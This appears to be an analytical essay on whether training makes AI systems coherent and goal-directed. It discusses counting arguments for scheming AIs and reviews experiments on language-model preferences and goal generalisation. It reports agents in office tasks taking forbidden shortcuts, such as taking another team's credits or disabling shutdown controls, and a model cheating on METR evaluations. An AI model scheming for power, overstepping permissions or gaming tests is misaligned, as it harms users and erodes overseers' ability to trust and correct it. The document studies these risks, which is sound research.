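The compression argument can also be misleading if we measure only the goal. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a short sentence, but pursuing it well requires knowing about factories, markets and people, and how to deal with each. A commenter on the essay imagined an AI that gets into trouble for demolishing a homeless shelter to expand its paperclip factory. The AI could respond by secretly planning to take over the world, but the commenter thought it would be simpler for it to keep making paperclips and give up on clever schemes. Which response is simpler depends on what the AI has already learned, because machinery it built for other tasks adds no complexity when it is reused for a new goal.

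Even a network that does search may not pursue its internal objective in a general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many operation plans, estimates the chance that each would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considers more plans, it will find ones that exploit the estimator's errors, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. More search makes the system better at getting a low estimate, but a hospital manager could easily name a better plan. The example assumes that the estimator has information only about past medical plans. An estimator with a good model of lawsuits and people would be harder to exploit, and the system would then look more like an agent that wants to avoid lawsuits.

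Pretraining on human writing also biases models towards human-like behaviour, and reinforcement learning doesn't remove this bias completely. Many models probably finish training without learning profitable ways to cheat because they never tried any. People pursue goals, but they also follow habits and rules and stop when a result is good enough. The bias therefore favours a moderate amount of goal pursuit, and it should weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning.

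### The counting argument

Much of the debate about inductive bias concerns schemers. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, for the sake of some goal that extends beyond the training task. The researcher Joe Carlsmith examined the arguments for expecting them in his report *Scheming AIs*. One of them works by counting:

1. An AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as following instructions or getting the reward itself.
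2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would serve nearly all of them.
3. There are therefore more kinds of schemer that earn high reward than kinds of non-schemer.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern of a counting argument: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

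Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add pairs of numbers below 10,000 from only 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums. If every function that fits the 992 examples were equally likely, the network should get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. But networks do generalise to new problems, even though networks that don't are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on extra examples, and produced some that fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

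Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to use the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose that only 100 goals would earn full reward in training. One is to follow instructions and one is to get reward. The other 98, which lead to scheming, are each to own as much as possible of a different material. The 98 materials fall into eight groups, such as metals and plastics.

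| What we treat as equally likely | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Each of the 100 goals | 98% |
| The two other goals and each group of materials | 80% |
| Scheming and not scheming | 50% |
| Following instructions, seeking reward and scheming | 33% |

The AIs are the same in every row, so choosing between the rows requires knowing something about how training selects goals. The count was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

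Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version of the argument either. He finds a "hazy" version more persuasive, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it. In a comment beneath the AI Optimists essay, he imagines that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food, and counting cuisines gives 33%. Without knowing Bob's tastes, we should still give Chinese food substantial weight. If we then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we can infer that he has preferences about leisure, but little about what he eats.

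The comparison makes the evidence from generalisation look a little weaker than it is, because overfitting and scheming both depend on how gradient descent chooses among networks that fit their training, whereas golf and food have little in common. But Carlsmith is right that the evidence isn't conclusive. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so it has generalised too, and a preference for networks that generalise doesn't obviously rule out schemers.

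The large number of possible scheming goals may also matter less than it seems to. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals. If training favours non-scheming goals at all, 100 steps are enough to cancel the difference, and training a large model takes far more than 100 steps.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of schemers emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That is too confident, because their objection mainly removes the counting argument for schemers. The dispute also concerns only what the system's goal is. Carlsmith's report assumes that the system earns its reward by pursuing some goal, so the counting argument gives no reason to expect general goal pursuit.

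### Simplicity against speed

If inductive bias favours short descriptions, as the simplicity bound in the last section suggests, schemers may have an advantage that doesn't depend on a uniform count. Since almost any long-term goal leads to scheming, training can pick the simplest such goal. But a schemer has to do extra thinking to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and to keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating.

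Carlsmith uses rough numbers to compare a schemer's advantage in simplicity with its disadvantage in speed. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept takes a million parameters on average, or 0.0001% of the model, so a schemer with the simplest possible goal saves at most about that much. The real saving is probably smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its trainers want. Now suppose the model can take 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input. Using ten of them to decide to do well in training takes up 0.1% of those steps. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the disadvantage in speed outweighs the advantage in simplicity.

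He calls this calculation "very initial and hazy", and it fits current systems poorly because a model that writes out its reasoning can reach the conclusion once and reuse it. Both differences are also small enough that accidents of training, such as when the developer stops, could outweigh them.

Another of Carlsmith's arguments concerns efficiency. He compares two equally intelligent people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. The one who loves the work will probably stack better, because his tastes and habits all concern bricks. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument, since AI systems may not resemble people in this respect. If they do, training on a single task favours systems that care about the task directly over those that reason from a distant goal.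 The paperclip lover would have the advantage only when the job changed and his knowledge of bricks was no longer enough.

### Different motives with the same reward

The behavioural selection model combines these arguments. It treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many computations inside the network, called cognitive patterns. For example, one pattern might make a cleaning robot reach for nearby rubbish. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's choices would change without it. Training increases the influence of patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, so it selects patterns by their effects on behaviour.

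In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a certain result. The result can be a world full of paperclips or just a closing bracket after every opening one, so the definition covers both general goals and context-specific heuristics.

Suppose developers train a coding assistant whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus another model's grade of the code. The assistant could get the highest reward with any of three very different motives.

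| Motive | Why it does well in training | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The AI wants reward, or something closely tied to it, such as influence after release | Keeps following whatever still counts as success |
| Scheming | The AI wants something that influence after release would help it get | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A well-tuned mixture | The AI wants to pass tests and to please the grader, in the right proportions | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble training |

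The motive the developers intended may do worse than all three. If some of the tests are faulty, an assistant trying to write correct code will fail them, but one trying to pass the tests will not.

Since several motives fit equally well, which one we get depends on the other half of the model, the implicit prior. This covers everything besides reward that makes a pattern more or less likely, including simplicity, speed, the number of similar patterns, and habits from pretraining. If the prior odds of fitness-seeking, scheming and the mixture are 1 to 1 to 8, and all three earn the same reward, training leaves those odds unchanged, as in Bayes' rule. The comparison is loose, because more reinforcement learning gradually wears away the habits from pretraining but may not affect a bias towards simplicity. The prior can also favour a motive that earns slightly less than the maximum, since developers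 never train a model until its behaviour is perfect.

If the three motives lead to the same actions during training, watching the assistant there can't show which one it has, however long someone watches. All three assistants would also be equally efficient at earning reward during training. On an unfamiliar task, though, the fitness-seeker and the schemer would work out what served their goals, while the mixture might contain no motive that fits the task.

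Belrose and Pope would question whether a system has a hidden goal to discover. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's world, small black dots are nearly always flies, so evolution could not favour a frog that aims at flies over one that aims at dots. They conclude that a goal is just a summary of behaviour, and that a system has the right goal in every sense that matters if it behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. That is reasonable for the frog in its usual pond, but if somebody fills the pond with black plastic beads, the two descriptions predict that the frog will eat different things. Similarly, people often use AI systems in ways that nobody anticipated in training.

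Developers also test a model before release and retrain it if they dislike what they find. For example, they can offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward will accept, but one that wants influence after release will refuse, and so will one with good motives. Testing and retraining in this way removes some motives that training alone can't, but it may miss the more careful schemers.

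The model's main weakness may be that it treats all training episodes as interchangeable. If an assistant is caught cheating early in training, it may never try again, even though a subtler trick would have earned reward. In that case, the assistant's learning depends on the order of events as well as on which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Which goals carried over in mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small agents in mazes. Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid containing a goal object, such as a red cross, in one of three colours and four shapes. The agent lost 0.1 points per move and gained 1 point for reaching the goal. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal and another 96 on one goal followed by another, with three million steps for each goal. They also trained 190 agents in mazes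 that sometimes contained a second, worthless object.

They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They tried all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times each, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never been part of a goal. To see if the choices fitted together, they gave each object a score $V$, as in chess ratings, so that the chance of choosing A over B is

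$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

An object that scores 200 points more than another should win 76% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent preferred in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of the predictions were correct. Training did not require the agents to rank objects like this.

An agent trained only on red crosses would have earned the same reward whether it learned to value crosses, red things, or only red crosses, so the training objective can't explain which it learned. In general, preferences for shape carried over from training more than preferences for colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. One exception was the agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Earlier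 studies of convolutional networks, the type used here, had also found a bias towards shape, so the architecture is the likely cause.

Brown and Young went on to predict preferences from an agent's training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. If an agent starts out valuing nothing and trains on goal $g$ until its preferences settle, the value of any object $x$ is

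$$v(x) = v(g)\,\frac{k(x,g)}{k(g,g)}$$

Here $k$ measures how similarly the network treats two objects. Brown and Young estimated it from the agents' choices. The red cross's similarity to itself, $k(g,g)$, is 12.57, compared with 7.87 to a blue cross and 3.66 to a red diamond. An agent trained on red crosses should therefore value a blue cross 63% as much as its goal, and a red diamond 29% as much.

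The method also helps explain what happened when the goal changed. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses kept its preference for blue things and diamonds, because nothing in the second stage penalised it. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. According to the formula, training on red diamonds already gives a red cross 42% of its final value, so the second stage has to add only the other 58% and the agent learns less about crosses.

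When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could noticeably change the agent's preferences, which the Bayesian approximation would not predict. But order had only a small effect on average, as the table shows for pairs in which the agent had a clear preference.

| What the prediction takes into account | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All training stages, in order | 87.7% |
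| All training stages, ignoring their order | 87.1% |
| Only the last stage | 77.3% |

The figures include agents that Brown and Young used to fit the method, though the method did almost as well on agents they left out. They trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one learning algorithm, and no agent had more than two stages of training. The order of the stages might matter more, or less, for a language model that goes through many of them.

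Brown and Young recorded which object an agent reached but not how directly it got there, so their study is better evidence of what the agents pursued than of how well they pursued it. The agents did not acquire a general preference for collecting objects, and most ignored most of the objects in the tests. Agents trained on a wider range of colours and shapes pursued more of the objects.

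## How coherent and goal-directed current language models are

We can judge how efficient a chess program is because the rules of chess define its goal. With a language model, we first have to find out what it prefers, if anything. Brown and Young inferred their maze agents' preferences from choices between two objects. Researchers have studied language models in a similar way, by having them choose between two possible worlds.

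### Choosing between possible worlds

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". Since the answer can depend on which option comes first, they presented pairs in both orders and counted how often the models chose each option.

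They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome has an average utility and a variance, which allows for answers that change from one attempt to the next. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $d$ be the average utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The model then picks $x$ with probability

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $z$. If the utility of $x$ averages 1, the utility of $y$ averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. On this measure, a model is coherent to the extent that the fitted utilities predict answers that weren't used to fit them.

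Larger models were more coherent and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would make a quarter of all triples circular, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. That could still be many circles, because 500 outcomes make 20.7 million triples. However, exploiting a circle would require being able to trade its outcomes for one another, such as parrots for property rights.

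Other tests examined expected utility theory more directly. More capable models assigned gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the prizes, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. They also tended to value situations according to where they would probably lead. This tendency disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so flexible curve-fitting alone did not produce it.

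The test most relevant to efficiency used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In the remaining cases, an observer who knew the fitted utilities could have named a better answer. It is unclear how much utility the models lost in those cases, since a second choice may be almost as good as the first.

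One result, however, is evidence of incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between \$1,000 now and other sums later, and found that GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve. On such a curve, \$$A$ in $t$ months is worth $A/(1+kt)$ today, where $k$ measures impatience. If $k$ is 0.1, an agent prefers \$1,000 now to \$1,500 in a year, which is worth only \$682 to it today. But if both payments are four years further away, they are worth \$172 and \$214, and it prefers the \$1,500. It would therefore pay to switch from the \$1,000 to the \$1,500 in advance, then pay again to switch back when the \$1,000 was due. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, so in this respect they were less consistent in planning over time. People discount in a similar way, so human writing is a plausible source of the habit.

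### What a forced choice hides

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" will appear to have a preference about everything. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model.

This matters for completeness, the axiom that Thornley's agent with the egg and the album violates. Mazeika and colleagues took the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. But a model with a preferential gap still has to choose one of the options. If it chooses at random, the fitted utilities of the two options come out almost equal, just as they would for an indifferent model. An answer of "depends" is also hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the question left out something important.

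The wording of a question can also change a model's apparent preferences. In the original experiment, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its preferences between nationalities became much weaker when the question made clear that the people would otherwise die. A utility function that changes with the phrasing is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do in a new situation.

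Numbers are harder to keep consistent than rankings. Suppose a model values hotel A at \$50 more than B, B at \$40 more than C, and A at \$60 more than C. The ranking is consistent, but no set of values fits the numbers, because the first two differences imply that A is worth \$90 more than C. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found large inconsistencies when they asked six models for numerical estimates of a person's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels. These estimates concern someone else's preferences, so they do not contradict the results on the models' own rankings. But an assistant that books hotels acts on such estimates, and inconsistent ones can waste its user's money.

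### Prizes that do not improve the work

If a model's fitted utilities describe its goals, it should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated the forced choices, using as options policies and numbers of lives saved across various countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so the models were highly coherent by the usual measure.

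The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the entries from the two versions without seeing which outcome each would fund. The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

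| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred prize made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The appeal to try hard made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. A model that wanted the prize, and expected better work to win it, would have done better work when offered it.

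One weakness of the test is that both prizes saved lives in three of the four categories, so a model might have tried equally hard for either. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Still, they did worse work for harmful prizes, so the prize description could affect them. The simplest reading is that these models respond to what a prompt asks, and that their answers to forced choices reflect some other disposition. If we judged their efficiency by the fitted utilities, we would be measuring it against the wrong goal.

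The appeal to try hard is more informative about efficiency than the prizes are. An observer judging by the quality of the work could name a better plan for most of these models, which is to write as if somebody had told them that the work matters. In Everitt's terms, they were not making full use of their abilities. However, some of the gain may come from length, since the incident reports grew by about 66 words and the judges tended to prefer longer entries.

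### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

"Incoherence" has another meaning in recent work on how AI systems fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

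Variance in an agent's behavior doesn't measure whether its preferences are consistent. A taxi passenger who buys the same three rides every morning because of circular preferences has no variance. Noisy estimates will cause a lot of variance even in an agent whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

A model can also have high error-incoherence and still perform well. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the larger model has only a twentieth of the total error and is much closer to efficient.

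Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, but this does not fully explain the pattern, because long attempts also had higher error-incoherence than short attempts at the same question, with about the same accuracy. However, giving most models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign that an attempt has already gone wrong.

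Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower bias and lower variance. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence went down. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

The same thing happened in an artificial task with a single, known goal. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each training example gave a position and the step the optimiser took from there. The researchers then had the trained networks take a series of steps on their own. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but bias shrank much faster than variance as network size increased. They concluded that the networks learned the right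 objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps.

That conclusion may apply only to imitation. The training scored each step separately, from positions the optimiser had reached, and never rewarded a network for getting to the bottom. A network that drifts off course after ten steps has therefore not been trained to recover. Reinforcement learning on the final result would penalise the drift directly.

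Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect scattered errors. They argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective are an extremely small fraction of all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by some rule), so we should not expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. This counting argument has the same gap as the one about schemers, because training does find some very rare kinds of network, such as those that can add.

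Scattered errors are often easier to fix than repeated ones. When researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If a model starts with a squared bias of 20 and a variance of 80, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 5 and the total error from 100 to 25. An observer who knows this can suggest a better plan for any model that answers only once, which is to average several answers, if the improvement is worth the extra computing power. Averaging doesn't help after an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

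### Training a model to act on its own beliefs

Coherence is also something developers can train for. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with six small models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one of their cases, the model reads about a student, estimates the probability that the student will drop out, and decides whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. With $c_{\text{FP}}$ for the cost of acting needlessly and $c_{\text{FN}}$ for the cost of failing to act, the model should act if its probability is at least

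$$p^{\star} = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}} = \frac{100}{1{,}100} \approx 9.1\%$$

If the model estimates the probability at 20%, the expected cost is 80 for offering support and 200 for doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore wastes 120 by the model's own estimate.

Before training, and without written reasoning, the models contradicted their own stated beliefs in a quarter to a half of their decisions. The larger models were hardly better. The models also changed their probability estimates after seeing the costs, although the evidence about the student was the same.

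Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on worked answers that combined the probability the model had given earlier with the action that follows from it. The models had no opponent, and the training objective rewarded coherence directly.

The training transferred better to new subjects than to new types of payoff. Models trained to answer directly made about as many wrong decisions on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones. When the type of payoff was new, such as bets after training on insurance and guaranteed payments, they still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. All of them still did better than before training.

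Models trained to write out their reasoning did even better on familiar types of payoff, where the three strongest misapplied the costs less than 2% of the time. But on entirely new types, three of the six did worse than they had before fine-tuning when told to reason. Fine-tuning seems to have taught these models a calculation tied to particular ways of presenting costs, and it may have displaced a more general method they already had. KataGo similarly learned to defend the rings it had encountered, but not rings in general.

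Training also made the models better at identifying missing information. In some cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training to answer directly, the smallest Gemma model was right in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

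The training objective explains the improvement on familiar cases but not all of the transfer to new subjects. Inductive bias, including whatever the models learned in pretraining, must have helped there. The result shows only coherence, because the worked answers used each model's own probabilities. A model could pass every test and still be wrong about which students drop out.

### A language model in a maze

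Researchers can measure efficiency more directly in mazes, because a standard search algorithm can find the shortest path. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square. The map showed the whole maze at every step.

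On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. It made no mistakes in grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were right in the densest mazes. Differences in accuracy compound over many moves. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97.3% accuracy would make ten correct moves in a row 76% of the time, while a model with 78.7% accuracy would do so only 9% of the time.

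Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the narrowest kind of heuristic, such as our warehouse robot's "head north". The model also handled intermediate goals. It succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door.

With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of the model's wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of attempts and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text that keys lead to progress in games. If so, pretraining gave the model a bias towards collecting keys, which helps when a door is locked but wastes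 moves when the key is useless.

Some of the mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal map of the maze. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct this map from the network's internal activity, and the best ones identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches are due to chance, because in an open area two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to its goal. Still, wasted steps can come from poor perception as well as from weak pursuit of the goal.

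The evidence that the model uses an internal plan is weaker than it is for the Sokoban networks. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict the model's next move 66.5% of the time, but it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered the stored information in every layer at once. In Sokoban, changing the map in a single layer was enough to redirect the agent.

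### When the official route is closed

In a maze, we know the goal because the researchers set it. At work, an assistant has a task and rules about how to do it, and the two can conflict. For *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to prevent a cloud service from running out of credit. It could scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or using somebody else's account.

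The researchers ran each of ten models three times on every version of each task, with eight versions per task. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The table gives the rates for six of the versions, with 210 runs in each.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
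| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague, official route open | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful, official route open | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless, official route open | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The models used a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped, as we would expect of an agent that chooses its actions for their results. Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In most of the cases confirmed by transcript review, the model had tried the official route first. Telling the model that the task was critical made no difference.

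It is harder to tell whether the models were efficient, because that depends on what their goal was. When the official route was blocked, they completed only 12% of the tasks. If the goal was to finish the task, taking the shortcut would clearly have been a better plan for the rest. If the goal was to finish the task within the rules, stopping was the right choice. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped and reported that the service was still short of credit, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team. When the official route was open, models completed 98.9% of the tasks, which either goal would explain.

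The researchers found no evidence of long-term planning against users. Reminding the Gemini models of the policy also helped. In a follow-up on three of the tasks with the official route blocked, the shortcut rate fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

### Seeking a score without a rival

It can also be unclear what goal a model is pursuing when its abilities are tested. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts.

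| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The model's behaviour was the same in every row, but the highest number is more than 20 times the lowest because of disagreement about what should count as success.

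GPT-5.6 Sol had no opponent in these tasks, so an agent can evidently cheat for a score without facing a rival. Training on imperfect scores could produce this behavior, as with the coding assistant that learns to pass faulty tests. But METR tested a finished model, so we can't tell from its results which part of the training was responsible. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

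Cheating is efficient only for some goals. METR usually counts a detected cheating attempt as a failure, so a model that wanted the highest official score would have done better to solve the task honestly where it could, or to cheat without being caught. METR finds it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see. If later models show much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

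### Which explanation fits the measurements

None of these studies varied both the competition and the learner, so none can show how much each contributed. Most of the models come from developers who compete for users, and that competition may have shaped the models' training in ways that no test of the finished models can reveal.

Competition is unlikely to be the direct cause of some results, though. Customers don't choose an assistant because its preferences among unrelated outcomes contain no cycles. If larger models rank such outcomes more consistently, that is probably a by-product of something else. Mazeika and colleagues also found that different models' rankings became more alike as the models grew, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. A model that predicts human writing well has to represent what people usually prefer, and those preferences are mostly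 consistent.

The training objective could then explain why larger models do better without any bias towards goal pursuit, since a larger network predicts the text better. Larger models often also differ from smaller ones in their data and later training, and we can't tell from a trend across sizes which of these matters.

How the models generalise is more relevant to inductive bias, and it gives little evidence of a strong bias towards general goal pursuit. GPT-OSS-20B kept its skill when the maze was turned around, but it also pursued useless keys. The models fine-tuned on decisions could handle new subjects but often failed on new kinds of payoff. In both cases, the models look like mixtures of general procedures and context-specific heuristics. These models are small, however, and any bias towards general procedures might be stronger in larger models or after more varied training.

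## Experiments that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment must test cases where the explanations predict different behaviour. High scores on the training tasks can't distinguish between them, because every explanation predicts those scores.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Training objective | Competition | Inductive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where waste remains | In situations that training did not score | Where no rival exploits it or does better without it | Where the learner's bias towards general procedures is weak |
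| When efficiency appears | As the training score rises | After rounds in which rivals exploit weaknesses | During solitary training, even on unfamiliar tasks |
| How much learners differ | Little, if they score equally well | Little, if they face the same rivals | A lot, even if they score equally well |
| What happens without rivals | Nothing, if the tasks stay the same | Efficiency doesn't develop, or fades with further training | Nothing |

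Suppose an agent has circular preferences among Californian cities and also among Norwegian ones. Taxi drivers in California exploit the first circle, but nobody in Norway offers the rides that would exploit the second. If competition makes agents efficient, the Norwegian circle should last. If the learning algorithm is biased towards a single ranking of places, both circles should disappear. If the training objective makes agents efficient, the agent should lose whichever circles reduced its reward in training.

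The timing of improvements helps separate the two explanations. Competition can remove a weakness only after a rival has exploited it, so if competition was responsible, the training records should show a run of losses followed by a fix. Inductive bias doesn't require such losses. If a warehouse robot uses an exit in the east wall the first time it encounters one there, reward cannot have taught it that route directly.

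We learn nothing by removing rivals from a finished system, since its parameters stay the same, so the experimenter has to continue training it without them. Suppose a robot spends 2% of its time checking for traps set by a rival. Once the traps are gone, it gets more reward by dropping the checks, so they should fade. A general way of getting around obstacles should remain, because the robot is still rewarded for getting past ordinary clutter. The experimenter would have to bring the rival back to find out what the robot has lost, because dropping the checks does no harm while there are no traps.

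### Two learners, with and without rivals

The basic experiment has four groups. Learners A and B are networks with different architectures, and each trains both alone and with rivals. In the warehouse, the rival is a second robot that earns reward by blocking the first one with shelves. Each learner's two groups get the same number of training steps. The experimenter compares A and B at equal training scores, since otherwise B might do better only because it learned the training tasks better.

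All the robots then face new warehouses without a rival. A search program looks for a shorter route than the one the robot took, and the experimenter counts how often it finds one. The program is the observer in our definition of efficiency. These invented results show how often it found a better plan:

| Learner | Alone | Alone, on recorded situations | With rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 14% | 12% |
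| B | 10% | 9% | 8% |

Ignore the middle column for now. Rivals reduce missed plans by 8 points for learner A and 2 points for learner B, so the average effect of competition is

$$\frac{(20-12)+(10-8)}{2} = 5 \text{ points}$$

Learner B misses 10 points fewer than A when both train alone, and 4 points fewer when both train with rivals. The average effect of the learner is therefore

$$\frac{(20-10)+(12-8)}{2} = 7 \text{ points}$$

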